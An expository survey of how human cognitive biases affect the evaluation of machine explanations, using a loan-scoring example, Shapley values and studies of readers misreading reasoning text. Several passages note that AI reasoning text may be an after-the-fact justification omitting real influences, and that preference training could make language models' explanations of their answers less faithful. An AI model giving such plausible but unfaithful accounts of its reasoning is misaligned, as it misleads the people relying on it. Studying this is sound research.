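# Human cognitive biases in reading machine explanations: framing, focusing and illusory correlation

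## Machine explanations and three ways of misreading evidence

A machine explanation is any output meant to show why a model produced a given result. It can be a chart, a highlighted passage, a contrast case or a few sentences of prose. Researchers in explainable AI build them because modern models are too large and complex to read directly, and because people who act on a prediction (a loan officer, a doctor, a judge, a fact-checker) often want a reason for it. A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to misjudge evidence. Psychologists have studied such biases for decades, mostly with no machine involved. These biases can also affect research on machine explanations, when people misread an explanation and then rate its quality for a researcher.

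### One loan, explained several ways

A hypothetical lender uses a model to score loan applications out of 100. The average score is 60, and the lender approves any application that scores 50 or more. One applicant, who earns 42,000 euros a year and owes 30,000, scores 45, so the lender rejects the application.

A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a single prediction. Here the prediction starts at the average of 60, income adds 5, and debt subtracts 20, for a result of 45. Software usually draws these contributions as a bar chart, with a short bar to the right for income and a bar four times as long to the left for debt.

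If the application is a written document, the same numbers can be shown as colour. The sentence about the debt is dark red, the one about income is pale green, and the rest of the page is white. This is a *saliency map*, a feature attribution shown as highlighting over the words or pixels of the input. It shows which sentence counted most, but it leaves out the average of 60 and usually the numbers themselves.

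A *counterfactual explanation* states what change to the input would have changed the prediction. For example, if the applicant's debts had been 22,000 euros instead of 30,000, the score would have been 50 and the loan would have been approved. The bar chart doesn't give this figure, so the lender has to find it by running the model again on altered applications. The search may well find several answers, such as a slightly higher income together with a slightly smaller debt, and whoever designs the explanation chooses which of them the applicant sees.

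Another type is the *natural-language explanation*, a prose account of the prediction, such as "Your existing debt was the main reason for the low score. Your income counted slightly in your favour." Language models now write most of these explanations. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), a language model received a forecast of household electricity consumption, the raw inputs and the attribution numbers sorted by size, and turned them into at most six bullet points. The prose in such a system is two steps away from the predictive model, because it summarises numbers that are themselves a summary of the model.

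*Reasoning text* is the step-by-step text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. A lender who gave the application to such a model might get a few lines that compare the income with the debt and end in a refusal. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns against treating this text as a transcript of the computation, because a coherent chain of steps may still be a justification after the fact that omits the real influences. Readers can make this mistake because the text comes before the answer and may help to produce it.

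### How a Shapley value divides the score

Some rule must produce the +5 and the −20. The most studied one comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a team's joint winnings among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used it to combine several earlier attribution methods into one framework, which they called SHAP.

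A Shapley value is the average change in the expected score when one of the applicant's details is revealed, taken over all the orders in which the details can be revealed. With nothing known, the expected score is the average, 60. Suppose revealing the income first raises it to 68 and the debt then lowers it to 45, so income contributes +8 and debt −23. If the debt is revealed first, it lowers the expected score from 60 to 43 and the income then raises it to 45, so debt contributes −17 and income +2. The contributions depend on the order because, in this model, a decent income helps less once the debt is known. The Shapley values are (8 + 2) / 2 = 5 for income and (−23 − 17) / 2 = −20 for debt.

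With more features there are more orders, and the general formula collects them by subset:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the full set of features, S runs over every subset that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The term in square brackets is what feature i adds to S. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. For income in the loan case there are two subsets (the empty set and debt alone), each with a weight of one half. The base value plus all the contributions always equals the prediction. Twenty features have over a million subsets, so software either samples them or, for models built from decision trees, uses the tree structure to compute exact values.

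Lundberg and Lee also gave a uniqueness theorem, which gives the method much of its authority. Only one additive division satisfies three conditions: the contributions sum to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's share never falls when a change to the model makes it contribute more. The theorem doesn't show whether those conditions capture what an applicant means by "the reason".

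### What the −20 does not claim

The model needs a complete application, so someone has to decide what replaces a missing debt figure. The replacement values can come from other applicants with the same income or from all applicants. If income and debt are related in the data, these two options generally produce different Shapley values. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that both options have drawbacks. The first requires an extra model of how the features are related, and the second gives the lender's model combinations that may never occur among real people.

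They also work through what happens when one feature duplicates another. If the lender's file gains a second column that copies the debt, and the scores of all real applicants stay the same, applying their argument to the loan figures under the first option gives income +4 and each debt column −9.5. Income has lost a point. Debt is now split into two bars that total −19 instead of −20, and each is less than half as long as the original. A person who compares bar lengths would conclude that debt had become much less important, even though the new column only repeats the old one.

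An attribution also depends on the baseline it is measured against. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input gets half the credit if the baseline sets both to 0, but the second gets all of it if the baseline sets the first to 1 and the second to 0. Both results are correct because each describes the change from a different baseline. In the loan case, the −20 is relative to the average applicant, and it could be quite different relative to the average *approved* applicant.

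The most consequential misreading is causal. Sarpong and Commey list three statements from published applied work that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions. For the loan, these would be that the debt caused the low score, that one more unit of debt would cost another 20 points, and that debt matters more than income for whether people really repay. The first is the least clear-cut, since the lender can rerun the model with a different debt and see how the score changes. But the −20 is an average over subsets and need not match that change. The third is about borrowers rather than the model, and a model can predict repayment well from things that don't influence it.

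*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's own documentation, simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service and trained a model to predict who would renew. Customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, and SHAP showed this accurately. This happened because people who needed the product used it more, ran into more bugs and bothered to report them. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and encountering one had a slightly negative effect. Managers would be unlikely to act on this result by adding bugs. The result for advertising is more worrying. Advertising also got a positive attribution despite having no effect on renewal, but the idea that it keeps customers is plausible, so the result is less likely to be checked. The simulation is artificial, but this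 also means the true effects are known.

A Shapley value of zero is as easy to misread as one of −20. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs cases in which an exactly computed Shapley value is zero for a feature that is relevant to the prediction and nonzero for one that is irrelevant. According to *Null importance* (2026), the meaning of a zero depends on the choice of the value function v, which determines whether the number concerns interventions on a feature, statistical association, or the model's error.

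### Faithful, plausible, persuasive

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output; some studies call it correctness or fidelity. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept conflating the two and should stop. Researchers still use this distinction, for instance in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

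Suppose the lender's model had ignored the debt and taken off 20 points because the applicant submitted the form after midnight. Perhaps late forms happened to correlate with missed repayments in the training data. The explanation "The time of submission lowered your score by 20 points" would then be faithful, but most people would take it for a software fault. They would find "Your debt lowered your score by 20 points" convincing, even though it would be false.

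*Persuasiveness* is how far an explanation moves readers towards accepting the output it accompanies. Jacovi and Goldberg note that some authors use the word to mean plausibility, but an explanation can have one without the other. An applicant may fully believe that the debt lowered the score and still think the refusal unfair, so the explanation is plausible but not persuasive. Conversely, a loan officer who cannot follow the bar chart may accept the score because a chart is there.

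It is easy to produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people. It learns to write what a person would have written, but nothing in that training ties the text to the model's own computation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) extends the concern to large language models, arguing that training on human preferences could make their explanations of their own answers less faithful. This is more a hypothesis about incentives than a measured effect. People do something similar. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists justification and persuasion among the ordinary purposes of human explanation, along with teaching and learning.

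Researchers can test faithfulness without asking people to judge the explanation. One check replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and computes the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it does not reflect what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation, a method for drawing saliency maps, failed this check, but that passing it is necessary and far from sufficient for faithfulness. Another check deletes the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes, though deletion can produce an input unlike anything in the training data. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail in some cases and want faithfulness measured by degree.

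### Three biases

A *framing effect* is a change in judgement caused by describing the same information differently. For example, a train that runs on time nine days in ten sounds better than one that runs late one day in ten, although the two are equally punctual.

The *focusing effect* is the tendency to give too much weight to what draws attention and too little to the rest. For example, someone rents a flat for its balcony and only then thinks about the hour's commute, which will take up far more of their week than the balcony will.

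*Illusory correlation* is seeing a relation between two things that are unrelated, or less related than they seem. For example, a man with a bad knee is sure that it aches when it rains. He remembers the wet days when it hurt but has not counted the dry days when it hurt or the wet days when it did not.

The loan explanation can be misread in each of these ways even if it contains no errors. The lender can describe the same score as 45 points earned out of 100 or as 55 points lost. The dark red sentence about debt can draw attention away from everything on the page that has no colour. A loan officer who has read a few dozen explanations may remember two self-employed applicants with long debt bars and conclude that the model gives self-employed applicants lower scores, although employment status is not among its inputs.

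### How a reader's bias becomes an error of measurement

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to show it to people and ask them to rate how clear, convincing or satisfying they find it, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. This is the right way to learn how convincing the explanation is, but readers don't understand the model well enough to judge whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood it that well would have no use for the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* requires that any check be able to refute the explanation it checks, and a reader who sees only the explanation and the output can seldom do that. The rating then depends partly on the explanation and partly on the reader's habits.

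Averaging over more readers cancels out random differences between people, but not a bias that most of them share. Suppose readers add about one point whenever an explanation names a familiar cause, so that the false explanation of the loan decision (debt) gets a 4 and the faithful one (a form sent after midnight) gets a 3. Ten thousand more readers would make the estimate of this gap more precise without removing it. A bias that raised every score by the same amount would do less harm because the ranking would stay the same. Biases that depend on features of the explanation, such as its wording or what it highlights, can put a false explanation above a true one.

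It helps to give people a task in place of a questionnaire, but a task measures faithfulness only if its design rules out other routes to success. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would do better at deciding when to trust the model, because the highlighting looks sensible in the right cases, and yet every highlight would be false by construction. Such a system would be useful and completely unfaithful. For the same reason, Sun keeps utility, meaning help towards a user's actual goal, as a third quantity beside faithfulness and plausibility. (Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, is a task aimed more directly at understanding.)

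Highly rated explanations may not be useful either. Lukassen and colleagues used a type of prose explanation that had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility in an earlier study. They asked two language models, standing in for lay readers, to judge how large the error of each electricity forecast was. Given the attribution numbers and the forecasting model's accuracy figures, the judges chose the right error range 41.7 per cent of the time. When the prose was added, they did so 39.2 per cent of the time, a difference well within chance. The experiment measures usefulness separately from the quality of the text, but it is not evidence about human biases because the judges were not people.

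The error also grows when developers use reader ratings to choose explanations. A developer who tries ten versions and keeps the one readers rate highest selects for whatever raises ratings. If naming a familiar cause adds a point, the chosen version will tend to name one, and the refused applicant will read about debt whether or not debt contributed to the refusal.

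## Three views of what a reader's approval shows

Researchers disagree about whether a developer who keeps the best-rated of ten explanations has made a mistake. Some think ratings are the right guide, because explanations exist for the people who read them. Others would keep ratings out of any test of faithfulness. A third group gives readers a task and counts their correct answers. These views overlap, and several of the papers behind them contain a warning that could support another view.

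### Explanations are for readers

The simplest argument for asking readers to judge an explanation is that they have to be able to understand it. A bar chart that reproduces the lender's model perfectly is useless to an applicant who can't read it. Another argument is that a lender can check a prediction against what the borrower later did, but there is no list of true reasons to check an explanation against, and what counts as a good explanation depends on who wants it. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare the engineers of a self-driving car, who may want a detailed explanation for safety work, with its driver, who needs one short enough to take in on the road.

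Yang, Du and Hu propose evaluating explanations on three levels. The lowest is generalisability, or how well the knowledge in an explanation holds up on new cases. The next is fidelity, their word for faithfulness. The highest is *persuasibility*, which they define as the explanation's usefulness to its users, as measured by satisfaction or comprehension. (This is not the same as persuasiveness.) An evaluator can then combine the levels, for example as a weighted sum, with weights that suit the users. Although Yang, Du and Hu treat the lower levels as the foundation, users' approval can make up for low fidelity in a weighted sum. With equal weights, an explanation that scores 0.5 for fidelity and 0.95 for persuasibility ranks above one that scores 0.9 for fidelity and 0.5 for persuasibility.

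Researchers usually measure persuasibility in one of two ways. They compare the explanation with human annotations where people would agree on the answer. For a photograph of a dog, an annotator draws a box around the dog, and the score is the area where the box and the highlighting overlap, divided by the total area they cover. For text, annotators mark the words they consider reasons. Where people would disagree, researchers run a user study and ask about satisfaction or trust.

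*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) takes this approach furthest. For their benchmark, PASTA, the researchers chose 1,000 images from four datasets and used 20 methods to explain the outputs of seven image classifiers. Some methods draw saliency maps, and others list concepts that the classifier relied on. Annotators rated 21 explanations per image, with five ratings for each of six questions, for a total of about 633,000 ratings. Among other things, they judged whether the explanation matched how they would explain the predicted class, whether they could trust it, and whether it was easy to understand. They also answered two questions about how much the explanation changed when the researchers altered the image. A psychologist helped design the procedure, and the annotators received training.

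They then trained a network to predict the ratings, so that a developer can score a new explanation without recruiting anyone. A pretrained vision-language model turns the explanation into a vector of numbers. A saliency map goes in as the image with the highlighting laid over it, and a list of concepts goes in as a sentence. A small network then predicts a rating from the vector. On images and methods absent from training, the best version's predictions of how well an explanation matched the annotator's own had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the most common human rating, compared with 0.84 for a single annotator. For ease of understanding, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.72. The score is therefore a rough substitute for these readers' ratings, and a poor one for ease of understanding.

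Twenty-four people gave all the ratings, averaging more than 26,000 each, and Kazmierczak and colleagues list the annotators' biases among the limitations.

Yang and colleagues don't treat approval as sufficient either. They cite an experiment in which satisfaction depended largely on how long readers took to respond and had no clear relation to their accuracy. They warn that aiming for satisfaction can produce explanations that persuade users without interpreting the system. They also defend explanations that readers find strange, because a doctor who dismisses every explanation that current medical knowledge doesn't support could miss one that points to something new.

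### What selection by readers can cost

In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) distinguishes two strategies for producing explanations. A *descriptive* strategy takes a form of explanation, such as a decision tree, and finds the version that matches the model most closely. A *persuasive* strategy accepts a looser match to suit the reader's preferences, knowledge or limits. Simplification counts as persuasive, so the term is not a criticism. For example, cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to ten makes it readable but less faithful to the model.

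The worry is that researchers will sacrifice fidelity for readers' approval without deciding to. Readers understand and trust models that fit their expectations, so past some point they give higher scores to explanations that resemble their own picture of the model, even when that picture is wrong. Researchers publish the methods that score best, and others imitate them. Whatever pleased the readers carries over into later methods, though nobody has identified what it was or measured how much fidelity was lost. Herman thinks machine translation can tolerate this better, because success there means matching human performance, whereas an explanation has to match a model.

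One remedy is to work in two steps. The developer first builds the most faithful explanation and measures its fidelity, and only then adapts it to readers, so that any loss in the second step is visible. The other remedy is to write the reader's expectations into the quantity that the software minimises when it fits the explanation. Herman proposes this term:

$$C_{user}\sum_i\bigl(y_{user}(x_i)-\hat{y}_{expl}(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

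Here the first y is the output that the user expects for case i, and the second is the output that the explanation implies. C is "user conviction", a number between 0 and 1 that represents how far users trust their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose a loan officer expects the rejected applicant to score 55, and the software adds this term to the squared distance between the implied score and the model's actual score of 45. If C is 0, the explanation implies a score of 45. If C is 0.25, it implies 47. If C is 1, it implies 50, which is the lender's threshold for approval, so the explanation would fit an approval that the model never gave. The developer can at least see the value of C, whereas one who simply keeps the best-rated version also trades closeness to the model's output for agreement with users, but at an unknown rate. However, finding out what users expect takes a lot of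 work, and any trait that the formula leaves out still influences the ratings.

Herman ran no experiment, and the argument depends on users' expectations affecting their trust or comprehension. Kazmierczak and colleagues provide a small test of what happens to faithfulness, though they had another purpose. They took RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image and measures how the classifier's score changes, and added their predicted human rating to its weighting of the results. On one image, going from no weight on the rating to full weight raised the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32 on a five-point scale and cut a measure of faithfulness by two thirds, from 0.098 to 0.033. On another image, the rating rose from 2.82 to 3.15 and faithfulness hardly moved (0.069 to 0.067). Two images can't show how common such a loss is, but Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that full weight on the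 rating neglects the model's behaviour.

They also made a milder use of the score, choosing among existing explanations for each image. The chosen explanations had an average faithfulness of 0.063, against 0.058 across all methods, and they conclude that developers can make explanations more interpretable without compromising faithfulness. But because the comparison is with the average method, it doesn't show how much faithfulness developers lose by choosing explanations on predicted ratings instead of choosing the most faithful one.

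Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst case, because an odd one might lead the judge to ask questions.

Their objection also applies to the boxes and words that annotators mark. Annotators mark what a sensible model should use, but an explanation has to account for a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. If a classifier recognises dogs by the lawns they usually stand on, a faithful saliency map highlights the grass and gets a low score because it hardly overlaps with the box around the dog.

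The two sides also disagree about explanations that are part of the model itself. Yang and colleagues say these have full fidelity, including attention weights, which are numbers inside some models that indicate how much weight each part of the input gets. Jacovi and Goldberg say this claim needs testing, and they cite work that casts doubt on attention weights. But excluding readers leaves only computational tests, and they concede that models can hardly ever fully satisfy the assumptions behind those tests. They still think plausibility is useful for other purposes.

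### Giving readers a task

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that evaluation largely came down to "you'll know it when you see it". They saw some sense in this, since an explanation ought to look reasonable to a human. But judging by eye can't establish whether a short list of features is better than a few typical examples, or whether a method that works in one application will work in another.

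Doshi-Velez and Kim involve people in evaluation because they think explanations matter most when nobody can fully specify the goal. If a lender could state exactly what fairness requires, a program could test the model for it. Lenders usually can't, so a person has to look at the model's reasons and notice if something is wrong. On this account, an explanation is good if it helps people notice such problems. The most direct test uses experts doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, and compares the machine's explanations with ones that other people wrote. A cheaper test uses lay people and a simplified task. The cheapest uses no people and measures a proxy, such as the number of features. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this last test is most appropriate once human experiments have validated the proxy.

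Two of the simplified tasks are forward simulation and counterfactual simulation. In the second, people see an input, an explanation and an output, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. The right answers in both tasks come from the model's behaviour, even where the model is wrong about the world, so the tasks can check whether people understand what the model does, but not why it does it.

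In the earlier loan example, the model took off 20 points for a form sent after midnight, but readers rated the false explanation (debt) above the faithful one (the time). A prediction task can reverse that ranking. Suppose readers have to predict the result of an identical application sent at noon. Those given the debt explanation expect another refusal. Those given the time explanation expect an approval, and they are right, because the score is 65 without the deduction.

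Although Jacovi and Goldberg object to human judgement, they list forward simulation among the ways to measure fidelity. Readers in such a test only use the explanation to make a prediction and don't grade it. Jacovi and Goldberg reject success at a real-world task, such as the trivia questions on which Feng and Boyd-Graber tested explanations, as evidence of faithfulness, and their example of the random highlighting was directed at such tests. Later experimenters, including Nguyen in 2018, have used forward simulation. The title of a 2022 paper by Colin and colleagues, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, states the principle.

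Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept readers' opinions as a basic check, and suggest showing people two explanations and asking which is better. Their larger plan is to record in a table how every method performs on every real task, then search it for common factors that make explanations work. Herman supports this search but expects trouble with it, because if readers' expectations affect the results, the factors will partly reflect the readers as well as the explanations.

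Testing readers with tasks also has weaknesses. Doshi-Velez and Kim leave open how to simplify a real task without losing what matters in it, and a test with lay people may be weak evidence about loan officers. A reader who looks only at the dark red sentence will also base predictions on it.

### What two reviews establish

All three camps assume something about how people misread explanations, and two reviews have collected the evidence. Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022), in *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*, selected 37 papers from a set of 285. They found that biases affect both the design of explanations and the user studies that evaluate them, and that explanations can reduce some biases and make others worse. The finding about user studies supports Herman's suspicion most directly.

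The review identified 53 biases, according to Brand (2023), a summary with the same title. Where a paper didn't name a bias, the reviewers supplied one from taxonomies, surveys and general knowledge, so the list is partly their interpretation. The count also doesn't show how large any effect is. The list includes change blindness, the failure to notice that a picture has changed, which could affect answers to PASTA's questions about altered images. In many cases the reviewers prefer to call the biases heuristics, because they don't always lead to error. Their research agenda includes working out which ones do harm and which deserve attention first. They also recommend supplementing user studies with maps of the regions that people consider important, which is the kind of human answer key that Jacovi and Goldberg reject.

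In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) classified failures that other researchers had reported, and ran no new experiment. They consider an explanation successful only if the model is accurate, the explanation is faithful to the model and meets the user's needs, and the user understands it. Some failures come from the system, which may give a false explanation or several that contradict each other. Others can arise with the user even when the system works properly, because the explanation has the wrong format, it contradicts what an expert knows, or a cognitive bias distorts what the user infers from it. They want developers to test faithfulness first, using technical tests that don't involve users, and then study users.

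The evidence behind Bove and colleagues' list of biases is uneven. Part of it comes from studies of people using AI systems. In some of these studies, an explanation increased trust regardless of its quality, and in another, showing a system's weaknesses early had a major influence on trust. Other entries are extrapolations. Bove and colleagues cite a 1991 psychology paper for the idea that bad outcomes attract too much attention and so erode trust in a system, and they write only that this may happen. The typology gives good reason to think that people misread faithful explanations, but its examples of biased inference don't include framing, focusing or illusory correlation, so the case for these three biases needs other evidence.

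These views are also hard to separate, as their remedies show. When a faithful explanation contradicts an expert's beliefs, one published solution is to build the expert's knowledge into the explanation, which Herman would call a persuasive strategy. Another is to change the model until its explanations agree with the expert.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether readers add their own content to an explanation. If an applicant uses only what the bar chart shows, a rating of 4 is a rating of the chart. If the applicant adds a story about why debt makes people default, the rating is partly for the story, and an explanation that leaves more room for such stories may score higher. Forward simulation has the same problem in a milder form, because readers can also use the story to predict the model's output, but wrong predictions can show that the story is wrong.

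The size of a bias also matters. If wording moves ratings by only 0.1 on a five-point scale, a developer can ignore it when two explanations are a full point apart. People who rely on ratings need the biases to be small relative to the differences between explanations, or at least to affect all the explanations equally. Herman's argument holds even if the biases are small, since repeated selection can build up a small advantage over many rounds of research.

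Researchers disagree about whether an experiment can remove a bias's influence. Doshi-Velez and Kim hope to isolate the quality of an explanation with controlled tasks, while Jacovi and Goldberg think human judges cannot grade faithfulness, however careful the design. Removing the bias also isn't always desirable. If loan officers read only the red sentence at work, an experiment that makes them read the whole page will measure faithfulness better but predict their decisions less accurately.

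## Do readers supply a story the explanation does not contain?

The bar chart for the rejected loan application shows two contributions, +5 for income and −20 for debt. An applicant may infer from it that people with large debts can't keep up another monthly payment and that the model has learned this from past borrowers. A reader's *narrative* is the causal story they construct from an explanation. The chart doesn't contain the applicant's narrative, though it is sensible and may be right. The bars would look the same if the model had learned something different about large debts, such as that they are common in a region with high unemployment.

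### How readers fill the gaps

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, trace this tendency to the way people explain each other's actions. They draw on psychological research that found people sort the causes of behaviour into a few everyday categories, or folk concepts. In their example, a self-driving car hits a wall. Debris on the camera made the software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so the car drove at 50, hit a bump that nobody could have seen and left the road. The sign and the debris are *representation causes*, because they affected how the software represented the world. The *internal representation* is the software's reading of the sign as a limit of 50. The bump is an *external cause*, because it contributed to the crash without changing what the software represented. People understand all of these by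 comparing them with a *contrast case*, such as the same drive with a clean camera.

Most machine explanations supply only some of these categories, and readers may assume the rest. Suppose a model classifies the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and a saliency map highlights a phrase in it. The map identifies a representation cause but doesn't show how the model represents the phrase or what change to it would matter. One reader may think the model is responding to a country, and compare the review with one that praises Indian food. Another may think it is responding to a type of food, and compare the review with one that praises fish. The two readers will expect different things from the model, although they saw the same map.

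Explanations that name a concept leave a different gap, because they don't show what the model took for that concept. If the explanation for labelling a photograph as a cat is that the model detected whiskers, readers will see whiskers in the photograph and assume the model detected those. It may have mistaken blades of long grass for whiskers. Jacovi and colleagues expect the same problem with a natural-language explanation such as "because it has whiskers". Prose may even make the problem worse, because it encourages readers to treat the model as a person, who would have looked at the cat.

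On this account, readers fill gaps in an explanation by imagining what they would have thought in the model's place. The habit isn't specific to software. Heider and Simmel found in 1944 that people attributed human-like behaviour to simple moving shapes.

A reader discovers that a narrative is wrong when the model does something that contradicts it. For this reason Jacovi and colleagues call an explanation successful if the reader's understanding of the model stays consistent with further examples of its behaviour, and they want readers to be able to ask for such examples. Faithfulness can help but isn't part of their definition. A refused applicant who gets only one letter has no other examples to compare it with, so they can go on believing a false narrative indefinitely. The argument is conceptual, so it can be used to predict where readers will go wrong but not to measure how often they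 do.

### The reader's own reasons as a yardstick

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned a similar idea into a formula and tested it on saliency maps. (This Yang is not the one who proposed persuasibility.) They assume that people start out expecting a model to decide as they would. When people see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn themselves for each possible answer. The better the map fits an answer, the more they believe that the model gave that answer:

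$$P(c\mid m,x)=\frac{p(m\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x)}{\sum_{c'}p(m\mid c',x)\,P(c'\mid x)},\qquad p(m\mid c,x)=\lambda\exp\bigl[-\lambda(1-\mathrm{sim}_c)\bigr]$$

Here x is the image, m is the saliency map and c is a possible answer. P(c | x) is the reader's belief in c before seeing the map. The term sim measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the map is to the average of the regions people marked for answer c. The number λ sets how much a poor match counts against an answer, and the researchers fitted it to the data.

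In one trial, people had to say whether a classifier had labelled a photograph "toaster" or "quill". Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 per cent of them expect "toaster" before they see the map, that the map has a similarity of 0.3 to the regions people mark for a toaster and 0.8 to those for a quill, and that λ is 4. Seeing the map then multiplies the odds of "quill" by exp(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4, which raises belief in "quill" from 30 to 76 per cent. In the real trial, people also switched from "toaster" to "quill", which was the classifier's label.

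The experiment used 89 images and measured each component of the formula separately. One group of 41 people predicted the classifier's label without a map, and another 46 predicted it with one. Two further groups, of 65 and 72 people, marked the regions they considered important for each label. Across the images, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those of the people who saw the maps.

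The 0.86 is impressive, but it doesn't measure how much of people's judgement comes from comparing the map with their own reasons. Yang, Folke and Shafto had not planned this analysis, and part of the agreement probably comes from the first ingredient, since people who can guess the label of a particular image without a map are likely to guess it with one too. A better test compares the full formula with a version that ignores the map. The full formula predicted people's answers significantly better (p = 0.006), so people do seem to compare the map with their own reasons.

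The evidence for the starting assumption, that people project their own answers onto the model, is weaker. Without a map, people expected the classifier to be right in 73 per cent of trials, but it was right on only 30 of the 89 images because the researchers had deliberately chosen many images it got wrong. People may have been projecting their own answers, or they may simply have believed that image classifiers are usually accurate.

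Comparing the map with one's own reasons can help. Seeing the map improved people's predictions by about 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong, since strange highlighting suggested a mistake, but made them slightly worse on average when it was right. Some classifiers reach the right answer using an odd part of the image, so a reader who finds the map strange will wrongly expect an error. Overall, people predicted worse with the map than without it on 33 images.

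### Which sentence led to which?

A saliency map has no order, so readers have to invent any sequence of events they want from it. Reasoning text already has an order and contains words such as "so" and "wait", which makes it natural to read each sentence as a response to the ones before it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether the connections readers see match the ones in the model.

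They needed a definition of a connection that didn't rely on anyone's reading. They took a sentence in the text, which they called the target, deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else and had the model write the target again. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the target depended on the deleted one:

$$c\to t\quad\text{exactly when}\quad\mathrm{next}(q,T)\ \text{and}\ \mathrm{next}(q,T\setminus c)\ \text{differ in meaning}$$

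Here T is all the text before the target t, and T∖c is the same text without sentence c. "Next" is the sentence the model writes when given the question q and one of these texts. The rule does not allow c to be the sentence immediately before the target, because the model will write that sentence again if it is removed.

Levy and colleagues switched off the randomness in the model's output, so that only the deletion could change the target. A second language model then rated how similar the old and new sentences were on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and excluded the ratings in between. They checked 200 sentences by hand and agreed with all the ratings.

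One of the questions they built this way concerns James, who runs three sprints of 60 metres three times a week. The model has to work out his weekly total (540 metres), and the target is the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four candidates are an opening remark about James, a restatement of the problem that includes the 60 metres, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and a remark about understanding the components. The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model continues instead with "So first, maybe I should find". A reader looking for the source of the number would choose the restatement, but deleting that makes no such difference, presumably because the original question is still there and also gives the distance.

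Eighty people with university degrees, all native speakers of English, answered 50 questions of this kind. Each question had four options, only one of them right, and participants could see how the target would begin if the right sentence were missing. High scorers earned a bonus. The average score was 29 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12 to 48 per cent. People spent 52 seconds on a typical question, and those who took longer did no better. A technical background, frequent use of AI and familiarity with reasoning text made no significant difference.

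Participants scored near chance, but they probably weren't just guessing. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same answer, which guessers would hardly ever do. That answer was right on 10 of these questions (40 per cent) and wrong on the other 15. (The paper's abstract gives 42 per cent, which isn't a possible score on 25 questions.) So participants shared an idea of how the text fitted together, but it was wrong more often than right.

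In one case, a model calculates the price of 16 glasses when each costs 5 dollars and every second one costs 60 per cent of that. It arrives at 64 dollars and then writes "Wait, is that right?" At least half the participants connected this doubt to the sentence where the model works out the discounted price. By the deletion test, the doubt depended on the first sentence, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers deleted that sentence, the model wrote "Therefore, the total cost should be" instead. A person who writes "wait" after a calculation usually doubts it, and participants seem to have read the model's text in the same way.

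Scores also varied with the model that wrote the text. Participants answered 37.8 per cent of questions correctly for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 per cent for Qwen-3, both open reasoning models. The lower score is worse than guessing, as expected if the story people saw led them away from the right answer. But each model supplied only about 25 questions, and the statistical tests account for differences between participants, not between questions, so new questions might produce a smaller gap or none.

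### What a single deletion misses

The deletion test can count a correct answer as wrong when a text repeats itself. In another problem, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many, and the target is the sentence in which the model multiplies 20 by 4. At least half the participants chose the sentence "And Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle". The calculation needs that fact, but the test marks their choice wrong because the model had repeated the fact just before the target, so deleting the first copy changed nothing.

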